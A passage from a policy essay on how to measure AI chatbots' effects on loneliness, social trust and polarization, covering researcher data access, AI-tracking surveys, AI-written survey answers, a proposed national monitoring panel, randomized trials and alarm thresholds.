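Researchers could not tell from ChatGPT's logs alone whether its users were lonely, even with full access. They would have to survey users and, with consent, link the answers to their accounts. The rules allow this in principle, since the safeguards in a request should still let researchers combine the company's data with other sources. A household panel with loneliness scores from before 2022 would be ideal. But a panel of 10,000 people in one country may contain only a few hundred who use ChatGPT for personal conversations, and some of those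 will refuse to have their data linked.

The companies' own experiments may be more valuable than their logs. Platforms constantly test changes on random groups of users, and Weller noted that researchers have asked for data on these tests. Suppose OpenAI gave a random tenth of its users a warmer version of ChatGPT for three months. Both groups would start out about equally lonely, so a later difference in loneliness would be an effect of the warmer version. A survey of 10,000 people from each group could detect a difference as small as about 0.04 SD, compared with 0.09 SD in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots.

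Like that trial, such a test could only compare versions of a chatbot. OpenAI would also have to keep the versions separate for months, which it has little reason to do if it wants to release improvements quickly. Researchers couldn't use Article 40 to order such an experiment, because it only gives them a right to existing data.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Platforms objected to the new rules, arguing that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Bruns points out in the summary of Weller's keynote that the same companies regularly sell such data to paying customers. This is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the data would be safe with researchers. The worry has a precedent, since an academic's quiz app collected the data of up to 87 million Facebook users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Chatbot data can be even more sensitive,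 because people tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook.

The safeguards in Article 40 are much stricter than anything Facebook required then. A regulator checks each project, and researchers may have to work in a secure environment. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who had reason to complain, write that as citizens they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted on 17 September, has sections on risk assessment, advertising and the protection of minors but none on researchers' access. So university lawyers will have to work out much of this themselves, and many will probably refuse when in doubt.

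Most studies of loneliness or trust would need a record of how many minutes each consenting participant used ChatGPT each day and for what broad purpose, but researchers wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations. OpenAI's study has shown that a model can sort messages by topic without a person reading them. Outsiders would still have to check how well the sorting works, since a model that labelled a novelist's dialogue as companionship would misclassify exposure, just as a bad survey question does. They could check it on conversations donated by volunteers, without reading anyone else's.

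Trade secrets are a weaker objection to sharing usage data. The number of minutes someone spends on ChatGPT reveals nothing about how the model works, although figures on growth and on users who leave would interest competitors. Under the rules, commercial considerations can justify stricter access conditions but not an automatic refusal.

Some platforms would prefer to test researchers' hypotheses themselves. This protects privacy and trade secrets, but researchers have to trust the company's account of its own data. Pierri and colleagues point to the 2020 election studies at Meta, whose temporary changes to its feeds affected what the research measured. They also note that the project's official observer concluded that regulation allowing independent research was indispensable.

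A company could also comply with a request by supplying data that is useless for this purpose. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymised figures in categories they have chosen. Monthly totals could show whether companionship use is growing in Germany, but not whether users are becoming lonelier, because nobody can link a total to a person's survey answers.

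## Surveys built to track AI, and the problem of AI-written answers

Company records can show who uses AI and how much, but not how lonely or trusting those people are. Several organisations now run surveys that track how AI use spreads and what people think of it, but these surveys rarely measure trust, loneliness or polarization. AI has also made it easier to fake answers to online surveys, which could distort established surveys as well as new ones.

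### Four surveys about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs the most international of these surveys, the Global Pulse, every two months in many countries. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson explains that the survey tracks how AI spreads, how much people trust it and what they think of its impact. When asked whom they trusted to act in their best interest, respondents ranked chatbots second, behind family doctors but ahead of faith leaders and elected representatives. Jackson doesn't say how many people answered or how the project found them. If they had signed up to take online surveys, they might be unusually comfortable with chatbots.

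NORC asked about AI three times in 2025 through AmeriSpeak, its panel of randomly selected US households. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November. With 1,100 to 1,250 respondents per round, the smallest detectable change is about 7 points, so the fall is probably real. In November, 5% had "a lot" of trust in information from AI and 45% had some.

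Pew Research Center asks about AI several times a year in its American Trends Panel. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) contains the questions from February 2026. Some of them are designed to account for people often not realising they are using AI. For example, Pew first asks whether people have a thermostat, then explains that some thermostats use AI, and then asks whether theirs does. It also asks chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and "for companionship". The Next Web (2026) reports that 10% use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 members of the same panel about using chatbots for health.

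The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people, a sample matched to the British population in the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The respondents also took part in the institute's month-long chatbot trial, so the survey may have missed people who dislike talking to chatbots. The 33% figure isn't comparable with Pew's 10%, because "social interaction" can cover much more than emotional support.

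| Survey | Sample | Frequency | First questions on AI | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Pulse | Many countries, recruitment not stated | Every two months | After ChatGPT's release | Use and opinion |
| AmeriSpeak AI series | Random US households | Three rounds in 2025 | April 2025 | Use and opinion |
| American Trends Panel | Random US addresses | Several AI surveys a year | Before ChatGPT's release, with chatbot use added in 2023 | Mostly use and opinion, with social trust in 2018, 2020 and 2025 |
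| UK institute's survey | 2,028 people matched to the census | One round | No later than 2025 | Emotional and social use |

Pew's panel is the most useful of the four for studying trust because it has answers from before ChatGPT's release. The 4,451 people who answered the trust question in both 2020 and 2025 have probably also told Pew whether they use chatbots, so Pew would need no new interviews to compare users with everyone else. If half are users and the design effect is 1.5, Pew could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points between the two groups' changes in trust.

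### Opinions about AI's effects

Asking people whether AI has made society less trusting measures their opinion of AI, not how much they trust each other. To answer correctly, they would have to know how trusting people were before AI, how trusting they are now, and how trusting they would have been without it. People are poor judges even of changes that official statistics track. In most years since the early 1990s, Gallup has found that a majority of Americans believed crime had risen nationally, although it fell for much of that time.

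Opinions about AI's effects also vary widely with how often people use it. In NORC's November survey, 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it, though both groups were judging the same society. If a tenth of adults went from never using AI to using it daily and adopted the views of daily users, the national share of optimists would rise by nearly 5 points, even if social trust were falling. A better survey would ask about trust and AI use separately and let researchers look for a connection.

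Adding a trust question to NORC's series now would not give it a baseline from before AI, because 49% of adults had already used AI in their personal lives when the series began in April 2025. If researchers took the baseline from an older survey instead, they could mistake a difference between the two surveys for an effect of AI. Recent trust figures from Pew and the General Social Survey, for example, differ by about nine points.

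### An AI agent that passed as a person

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a test of an AI agent that answered online surveys in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In 43,000 tests, the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) adds that the agent's answers were consistent with the person it was pretending to be. Westwood called this a potential existential threat to online survey research. The journal awarded the paper a prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

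Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he and others overstate the danger by conflating three things:

- a person asks a chatbot for help with some answers
- a person gives an AI agent a link to a survey, and the agent completes it
- an agent joins a survey panel and keeps taking part without any human involvement.

In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent in a well-run panel would also need a believable account history and would have to evade checks for suspicious patterns across many surveys. They also object that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld his code. That is a limitation, though publishing the code could have helped people commit fraud.

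The journal rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works at the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise it. The distinction is still a good one, because Westwood showed that standard checks can't be relied on to stop a capable agent but didn't show that such agents are taking many surveys.

### How common AI-written answers are

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than the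 flagged answers did.

Prolific funded this study and made the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. This result doesn't show that the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, points out that outsiders can't test the tool.

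*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been human, because people are probably more careless at home than in front of a researcher. Carelessness could explain all the failures on the platform with the 6% rate, but it is a less convincing explanation for 41%.

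The best evidence on people who use AI for help comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants to records of 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably over that period. Participants averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and 68% of them had used ChatGPT for at least one. The 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

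The 1% rate is probably too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 people used ChatGPT every week. But it could be too low, because about three-quarters of the people who had donated their histories also used another AI service more than once a month, and the study had no record of what they did there.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants about whether they had ever used AI on a study. Of those asked directly, 11% said yes. Other participants reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. By comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about AI, the researchers estimated a rate of 14% without learning any individual's answer. Researchers could use the same method to ask about AI companions if they suspected that people were too embarrassed to answer honestly. But the method needs large samples. In this study, the list estimate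 was less precise than the direct one, even though it came from four times as many people.

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as AI agents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Participants who failed AI-detection tests | 6–41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

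People who use AI to help word a survey answer may still be giving their own opinion. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the most common reason for using AI on written questions was needing help to express one's thoughts. However, Sehgal and colleagues found that in 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for personal answers such as attitudes or preferences. About half of assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

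### How false answers could imitate an effect of AI

False answers shift a survey's average by

$$\text{share of false answers} \times (\text{average false answer} - \text{average genuine answer})$$

Suppose 34% of genuine respondents say most people can be trusted, the same answer appears in 54% of AI-written responses, and 3% of all responses are AI-written. The survey would then report 34.6%, which is 0.03 × (54 − 34) = 0.6 points too high.

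An error of 0.6 points is far smaller than the 4.9-point change that the General Social Survey can detect between two rounds. But it equals more than two years of the historical decline in trust, and a larger sample would not reduce it. If the share of false answers stayed at 3%, every round would overstate trust by the same amount and the trend would be correct. If the share rose from zero to 15% over ten years, the error would grow to 3 points and cancel out a real decline of 0.3 points a year.

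If AI-written answers were less trusting than genuine ones, the survey would show a decline in trust that hadn't happened. This false decline would begin after ChatGPT's release and grow as AI spread, as a real effect of AI might. Comparing countries or age groups might not distinguish the two, because AI-written answers could increase fastest where AI use does. If 1% of answers were AI-written, the share found on Prolific, the error would be only about 0.2 points, so such answers are unlikely to have distorted trends much so far on platforms of similar quality.

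Polarization could seem to fall for the same reason. If genuine partisans rate their own party 50 degrees above the other, and 3% of answers give the two equal ratings, the average gap shrinks by 1.5 degrees, the same size as the effect in the experiment with AI-ranked social media feeds. Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that even modest contamination can make opinions look less extreme than they are.

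People who click through surveys for money have already produced false signs of social change. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 poll for *The Economist* in which one in five young Americans said the Holocaust was a myth, a finding that made international news. Good Authority reports that when Pew later asked its own panel, recruited by address, very few young people denied the Holocaust.

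Rare behaviours such as AI companionship are especially vulnerable. In an online poll of 11,114 Americans that Pew ran in November 2024, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many more than an honest respondent would. Suppose that 4% of genuine respondents use chatbots for companionship, and that 7% of the sample says yes to everything. The bogus share of apparent companion users is then

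$$\frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.04} \approx 65\%$$

The same people would also say yes if asked whether they often felt lonely, so the survey would show a strong link between AI companions and loneliness even if none existed.

### Random addresses and open sign-up

Pew's 2024 poll used an opt-in sample of people who had signed up to take surveys, rather than Pew's own randomly recruited panel. In 2023, Pew found that 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1–2% of respondents in randomly recruited panels.

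One reason is that cheating earns less on a probability panel. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, its methods chief Courtney Kennedy says members of the American Trends Panel take fewer than two surveys a month and receive $11 for each on average. Cheating with AI would earn them about $22 a month, while someone with five fake accounts on opt-in sites could in theory make $30,000. Fake accounts are also harder to create on a probability panel. NORC says it has met half the members of its AmeriSpeak panel in person and spoken to another quarter by phone. NORC sells access to the panel, so it has an interest in the comparison with opt-in sites, but Pew's figures support that comparison.

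This protects a panel against large-scale fraud, but less well against a genuine member who tires of a long questionnaire and asks a chatbot to finish it. Respondents could do the same in the web interviews of the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. An interviewer in the room would prevent this but would cost much more.

Probability panels are expensive to recruit, and opt-in surveys often give similar results for broad questions, such as whether adults approve of the president. But they are much less reliable for young adults and rare behaviours. This is a problem for research on AI, because young people are among its heaviest users and using it for companionship is still uncommon.

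### Remedies and their costs

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways to clean up the 2024 poll. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents said they had done. The second used a commercial prescreening service that tested people with short questions and checked their devices. The third kept only people whom Pew could find in a national file of registered voters.

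| Method | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Problematic written answers | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | – |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 67% |

The last column assumes that the design effect stays the same. Trap questions worked about as well as prescreening and removed far fewer people. Matching to the voter file made the sample worse, because careful respondents were more likely to refuse to give their name and address. Of those who refused, 3% said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them.

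All three methods also made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote slightly worse. The poll overestimated support for the Democrats, and bogus respondents had partly offset this error because they tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump.

These methods mainly catch careless people. An AI agent probably knows that only a few hundred people have visited the Space Station, so asking whether a respondent has been there is unlikely to expose it. Mercer classed 1% of written answers as probably AI-written, but notes that these were easy to spot and that it may have missed subtler ones. NORC describes the opposite kind of trap, a question that most people get wrong and AI gets right, but this works only until agents learn to make human mistakes.

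Telling people not to use AI is easy but not very effective. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that explicit instructions had less effect than the other measures they tested, although some AI agents identified themselves and refused to take the survey. Of the assisted submissions on Prolific known to have broken a ban on AI, all 60 that had received a payment decision were paid. Removing repeat offenders looks more promising. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, excluding the 5% of participants who used AI most would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. But a platform would have to identify those people without seeing their ChatGPT histories.

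Paying for better respondents may cost less than it seems. Gordon and colleagues found that platforms with their own panels charged more per response but cost the least per good response. Researchers can also run a small probability survey alongside a large opt-in one, as the polling company SSRS has done to detect bad data, but the smaller survey's sampling error can hide small distortions. With 1,000 people in the probability survey, a design effect of 1.5 and a much larger opt-in sample, researchers could detect a discrepancy in trust of about 5 points, but not one of 0.6.

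A long-running survey also has to avoid creating a break in its data when it improves its checks. If 3% of its answers were false in the way described above and it began removing them all in 2028, its trust figure would drop by 0.6 points that year. To prevent confusion, the survey could apply the old and new checks to the same answers for at least one round and publish both results.

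## What a public monitoring system would need

Data on trust and loneliness can inform a government's decision only if they arrive before it is made. The main decisions are whether to restrict products such as companion chatbots, whether to require changes to them, and whether to fund remedies such as befriending schemes for lonely people. Legislators are already making the first two kinds of decision, much faster than most surveys produce results.

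New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January. Under the law, chatbots may not claim to have emotions, flatter a child or encourage secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California passed laws in September that require independent audits of chatbots' risks to children. The laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states this year.

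Britain has moved almost as quickly. Illingworth reports that the government consulted the public from March to May and on 7 August announced a ban on social media for under-16s (*The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, 2026). On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under online safety law, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

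Each decision needs different evidence:

| Decision | What the government needs to know | How soon | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a feature for children | Whether it has contributed to serious harm | Weeks | Case reports, company logs |
| Require a design change | Whether users do better with the new version | Months | Randomized comparison of versions |
| Restrict a product for adults | Whether the harm to users and others outweighs the benefits | Years | Trials and panel surveys |
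| Fund a remedy | Who is lonely, and whether the remedy helps them | A year or more | Large surveys, trial of the remedy |

Funding a remedy is the only one of these responses that doesn't require showing that AI caused the harm. A lonely widower needs company whether or not a chatbot made him lonely. Restricting a product for adults requires the strongest evidence that it causes harm, because many adults may benefit from it.

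Policymakers need evidence, but the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its preliminary report in July that "by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late" (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). When a policy is easy to reverse, policymakers can act on weaker evidence and then measure the policy's effects. New York's law would allow such a test, since researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring states, but they would need to have surveyed both groups before 1 January.

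### What governments and researchers have proposed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most direct government programme. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a societal resilience team that maps how people use AI, studies who is vulnerable, builds data collection methods and risk indicators, and tests remedies. Its four priorities are emotional dependence on AI, overreliance on AI in critical decisions, fraud and financial instability. The information ecosystem is a secondary interest, and social trust and polarization are not included. The institute chose harms it believes it can feasibly track, which is sensible for a small team but means other organisations would have to measure the hardest outcomes.

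The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, wants national statistical offices to ask about AI in household surveys. Its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes five indicators: whether people use AI, whether they are aware of it, how often they use it, in which areas of life, and for which activities. The questions would cover only conscious use, because people can't report AI use they don't notice.

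Common questions would be an improvement because surveys now ask about different periods. Among those the ITU compared, a British survey asked about the past month, the EU's model questionnaire about the past three months and a UN survey about the past twelve. Someone who tried a chatbot once in the spring could count as a user in one survey and a non-user in another. But all five indicators measure exposure, and the areas of life the group discussed (learning, work, healthcare, creative activities and personal assistance) did not include companionship. Frequency of use, which some members suggested as a proxy for well-being or dependency, would be a poor one because an accountant may use AI all day without being attached to it.

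Two papers with authors at Google propose building long-run measurement into AI development. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for measures of how people change as they use chatbots, datasets that cover long periods, and training methods that use both. In its example, a user mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation, but if it happens once a week for ten weeks, it may be a sign of serious trouble that a safety test examining one conversation at a time would miss.

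Mitchell and colleagues also discuss models that estimate a person's loneliness or well-being from their writing instead of a questionnaire. They warn that these estimates are weak without careful validation, and that people who never mention a symptom may still have it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* adds that evidence on long-run effects usually arrives after developers have built a model, and rarely influences how they train the next one. It also notes that social media companies tried to look beyond clicks but mostly ended up measuring whether users kept coming back. A regulator that accepted return visits as evidence of well-being would repeat that mistake.

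These methods could detect trouble among users sooner than any survey. They can't show what is happening to people who don't use chatbots, and the companies would hold most of the data.

Official guidance in the US and EU also relies on companies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include monitoring after release. In practice, this monitoring draws on how companies integrate models into products, how people use those products, and reports of incidents. None of these measures trust or loneliness in the population. The UN panel covers democracy, information and individual flourishing, but its job is to assess existing research, so it depends on others to collect the data.

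The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a better model for measuring outcomes. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) recommends that governments collect data on loneliness and isolation more often, that countries share a global index, and that a ten-year effort establish regular data collection everywhere. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Social Connection (TAG-SC)*, a 20-member group advises on what the index should measure, which questions to ask, and how to turn the answers into national estimates. Experts can therefore settle the definitions before countries spend money on interviews. If the index also included a question on AI use, researchers could compare dozens of countries.

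### Finding rare but serious harms

A survey will rarely include the worst cases. If one person in 100,000 develops chatbot-related delusions each year, a survey of 70,000 people would include, on average, fewer than one. Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects, and regulators solve it by collecting reports from doctors and patients. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects such reports for medicines, to mental health harms from AI.

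*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports and found that companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, that isolation was common, and that the median person had used it for 12 months. These findings are useful leads for a regulator. But raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions, and second-hand reports more often described people who had lost insight into their condition, perhaps because relatives notice the worst cases.

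Reports alone can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. If cases and use both double in a year, the risk per user is unchanged. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts counts for estimated exposure and for reporting delays that make the latest months look too safe. It warns that its source, a database of incidents reported in the media, misses minor cases and overrepresents prominent ones.

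*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends starting with an exact question. One example is how many conversations there are each year in which chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, among US users who seek support for such thoughts. This question defines the people, the event and the period, and makes it clear that companies alone hold most of the data. Social media posts are a faster but rougher source. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses AI to sort people's accounts of harm. It found grief after a company shut down or changed an AI companion, a kind of harm that a standard questionnaire might well have missed.

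### A linked panel of 70,000 people

A government could measure the more common and slower effects with a single panel that combines the best features of existing surveys. The design below is an illustration, and its numbers depend on the assumptions given.

The panel would recruit people from randomly chosen addresses into three groups. A core group of 40,000 adults would provide the national figures. A trial group of 25,000 adults who use AI every week would receive offers to change their use. The third group would be 5,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, because the new laws mainly concern minors and children have taken up AI faster than adults. In the UK, eight in 10 children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

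The core has to stay out of the trials, since people who have been paid to give up AI no longer represent the public.

Core members would answer a ten-minute survey every three months, with a third of them answering each month. Half of the questions would keep the same wording for ten years: the standard trust question, the three loneliness questions, ratings of the political parties, some factual questions, and questions on what people use AI for, including companionship. The other half could change as AI changes.

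With a design effect of 1.5, this panel could detect a change in trust of about 2 points from one month to the next, compared with 4.9 points between two rounds of the General Social Survey. Over a year it could detect smaller changes, because it could compare all 40,000 people with their own earlier answers. If those answers correlate at 0.5, the minimum detectable change is about 0.8 points for trust and 0.017 SD for loneliness. The panel could then just detect the 0.02 SD rise in national loneliness that would follow if AI made a fifth of adults 0.10 SD lonelier.

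The panel would be less able to detect small differences among teenagers. If 9% of them took up a companion app, the smallest detectable difference between those users and the rest would be about 0.17 standard deviations. In a sample of 5,000 American teenagers, only about 300 would live in New York, so a study of that state's law would need extra interviews there.

A panel that starts in 2028 would have no data from before ChatGPT. The government could partly fix this by recruiting several thousand core members from panels that already existed in 2022 and adding their earlier answers to the new panel's data. People who stay in a survey for a decade are unusual, but researchers can compare them with the newer members.

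Members would also choose which other data to link. They might allow health and tax records but no chatbot data, or the minutes they spend with a chatbot but not the topics. Mitchell and colleagues favour "dynamic consent", which lets people revise such choices during a study instead of signing one form at the start. In the EU, researchers could try to get consenting members' usage records under Article 40. Elsewhere, they would mostly depend on members to donate their records. Since extra requests make people slightly more likely to leave a panel, the organisers should first ask a random half of the members, then compare dropout between the halves to measure the request's effect.

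SOEP's planned expansion would cost about €260 a year per added household. If each member cost the same, 70,000 members would cost about €18 million a year. This rough estimate excludes the payments for trials, and is several times the roughly $4 million a year that the US National Science Foundation pays for the General Social Survey.

### How randomized offers work

A national panel can't force anyone to use AI or give it up, but it can make offers to randomly chosen members. It can then compare everyone who received an offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not.

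Suppose half of the trial group is offered money to take a break from AI. In that half, 30% take a break, and in the other half 5% do so anyway. The offer has shifted use by 25 percentage points. If a break makes people 0.10 SD less lonely, the averages of the two halves differ by

$$0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.025 \text{ SD}$$

Researchers would divide the observed 0.025 by 0.25 to get the effect on people who took a break because of the offer. Comparing those who took a break with those who didn't would lose the benefit of randomization.

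The number of people required in each half, or arm, is

$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{\text{shift in use} \times \text{effect on users}}\right)^2$$

With a shift of 25 points, that comes to about 25,000 per arm. The size of the shift matters enormously:

| Shift in use | People per arm, for an effect of 0.10 SD |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 157,000 |
| 25 points | 25,000 |
| 60 points | 4,400 |
| 80 points | 2,450 |

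These numbers assume a single survey after the offer. In a panel, researchers also have each person's earlier answers and can survey them several times during the break. With one survey beforehand, four during the break, and a correlation of 0.5 between answers in any two surveys, about 9,400 people per arm are enough. The trial group has 12,500 per arm, so a quarter of them could drop out.

Offers of access work the same way, but few people have never used AI, and people in the control group can open a free chatbot at any time. A 10-point shift may therefore be more realistic, which would make the trial far too expensive. Offers of a different chatbot look more promising. If 60% of users accepted a version that flatters them less, the trial would need only 4,400 people per arm, even without any earlier answers, and its results would bear directly on whether to require that change.

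The method depends on the offer affecting loneliness only through AI use. An extra $40 a week might cheer people up, or pay for drinks with friends. The panel could offer the control group the same money for some unrelated task. The method also depends on hardly anyone reacting to an offer by doing the opposite.

Even then, the result applies only to people whose behaviour the offer changed. Those most attached to a companion chatbot would probably refuse to give it up for any sum a government would pay. Regulators may worry most about these users, but they would learn almost nothing about them from such a trial.

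### Warning thresholds and false alarms

A monitoring body should decide in advance how large a change would count as a warning. Otherwise a company can call a rise in loneliness trivial after the fact, and a campaigner can call the same rise a crisis, as has happened with social media. But a body that watches many indicators will see some of them move by chance. If it tests 20 independent indicators at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

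$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If it repeated the tests every quarter and the results were independent, the probability would reach 98% within a year. Real indicators are correlated, since people who feel lonely also tend to report less trust, so the true probabilities would be somewhat lower.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 indicators then has to pass a 0.25% test. That brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect:

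| Rule | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of detecting a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 indicators, each at 5% | 64% | 80% |
| 20 indicators, Bonferroni | 5% | 41% |
| 4 main indicators, Bonferroni | 5% | 62% |
| 20 indicators at 5%, confirmed in a second sample | 5% | 64% |

The last column is for a change that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time. With the correction for 20 indicators, the body would miss 59% of such changes instead of 20%. To detect 80% of them again, it would need nearly twice as many people.

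Uncorrected alarms would be hard to act on, though. If two of the 20 indicators had really changed, the body could expect 1.6 true alarms and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. With the correction, about one in twenty would be false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a compromise that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The body ranks its results from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on. It then finds the last result that falls at or below its threshold and raises an alarm for that result and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.9%, and the rest are large. Bonferroni flags only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four. The procedure helps most when several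 indicators change together, as they might if AI had broad effects, and hardly helps if only one has changed.

This panel is well suited to confirming changes in a second sample, because a different third of the core answers each month. An alarm in March could count as provisional until April's members showed the same change. Confirmation would take an extra month, and a brief but real change might disappear before anyone confirmed it.

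A threshold should also specify the smallest change that matters, since a very large panel can find statistically significant changes that are trivial. It should specify the response, too. A first alarm might require the monitoring body to check for changes in method and for AI-written answers, then compare AI users with non-users. A confirmed alarm might start a trial and require the responsible minister to respond publicly within 60 days. An alarm about national loneliness shouldn't trigger a ban by itself, because it doesn't identify the cause.

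*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes escalating case reports by severity instead of number, so that one grave incident can prompt action when hundreds of minor complaints would not. It also recommends separate baselines for different age groups. Longer sessions may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents, and an average across all ages could hide the difference.

### Who should run it and pay for it

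National statistical offices are the obvious choice to collect the data because they have experience with large samples and the law usually protects what people tell them. But they tend to be cautious about new questions, and few of their staff study chatbots. AISI has that expertise but is part of the government it advises. The statistical office could reasonably run the panel, while an independent board sets the questions and thresholds and outside researchers analyse the data. Fixing publication dates a year ahead would prevent a minister from holding back bad news until after an election.

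AI companies could easily afford to fund the panel, but *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that evaluators who depend financially on the companies they judge will have the same conflicts of interest as the companies' own staff. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary grants, because no company could withdraw its share after a result it disliked. But the companies would still lobby over the levy's size, and might expect a say in the questions. General taxation would avoid this but expose the panel to budget cuts. Parliament could instead commit ten years' funding at the start, about €180 million for this design.

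Continuity is a common weakness of such projects. WHO's ten-year data effort came from a commission that WHO set up in November 2023 for only three years. A panel would have to survive at least two changes of government to be of much use. If its budget were halved, the organisers should cut the sample and keep every wave. Halving the sample raises the minimum detectable change by about 41%, but nobody can fill in a missing year later. Sharing the fixed questions with other countries would also help, because the international series could continue if one government dropped out.

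Complete independence also has a drawback, since governments may ignore a body in which they have no stake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* makes this point about the UN panel, where scientists need freedom from political influence but governments want assessments that take account of political realities. A monitoring board could let ministers help choose which decisions the data should inform, but keep them out of the analysis.

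Privacy law would shape the panel from the start. The EU's GDPR gives extra protection to data on health and political opinions, both of which the panel would hold. Members would have to know which of their records researchers link and be able to withdraw. In the United States, a federal law known as CIPSEA requires agencies to get consent before using data collected for statistical purposes for anything else, and staff who disclose the data can go to prison. A new panel should have at least that much protection, since few people would share their chatbot records if the police could later obtain them.

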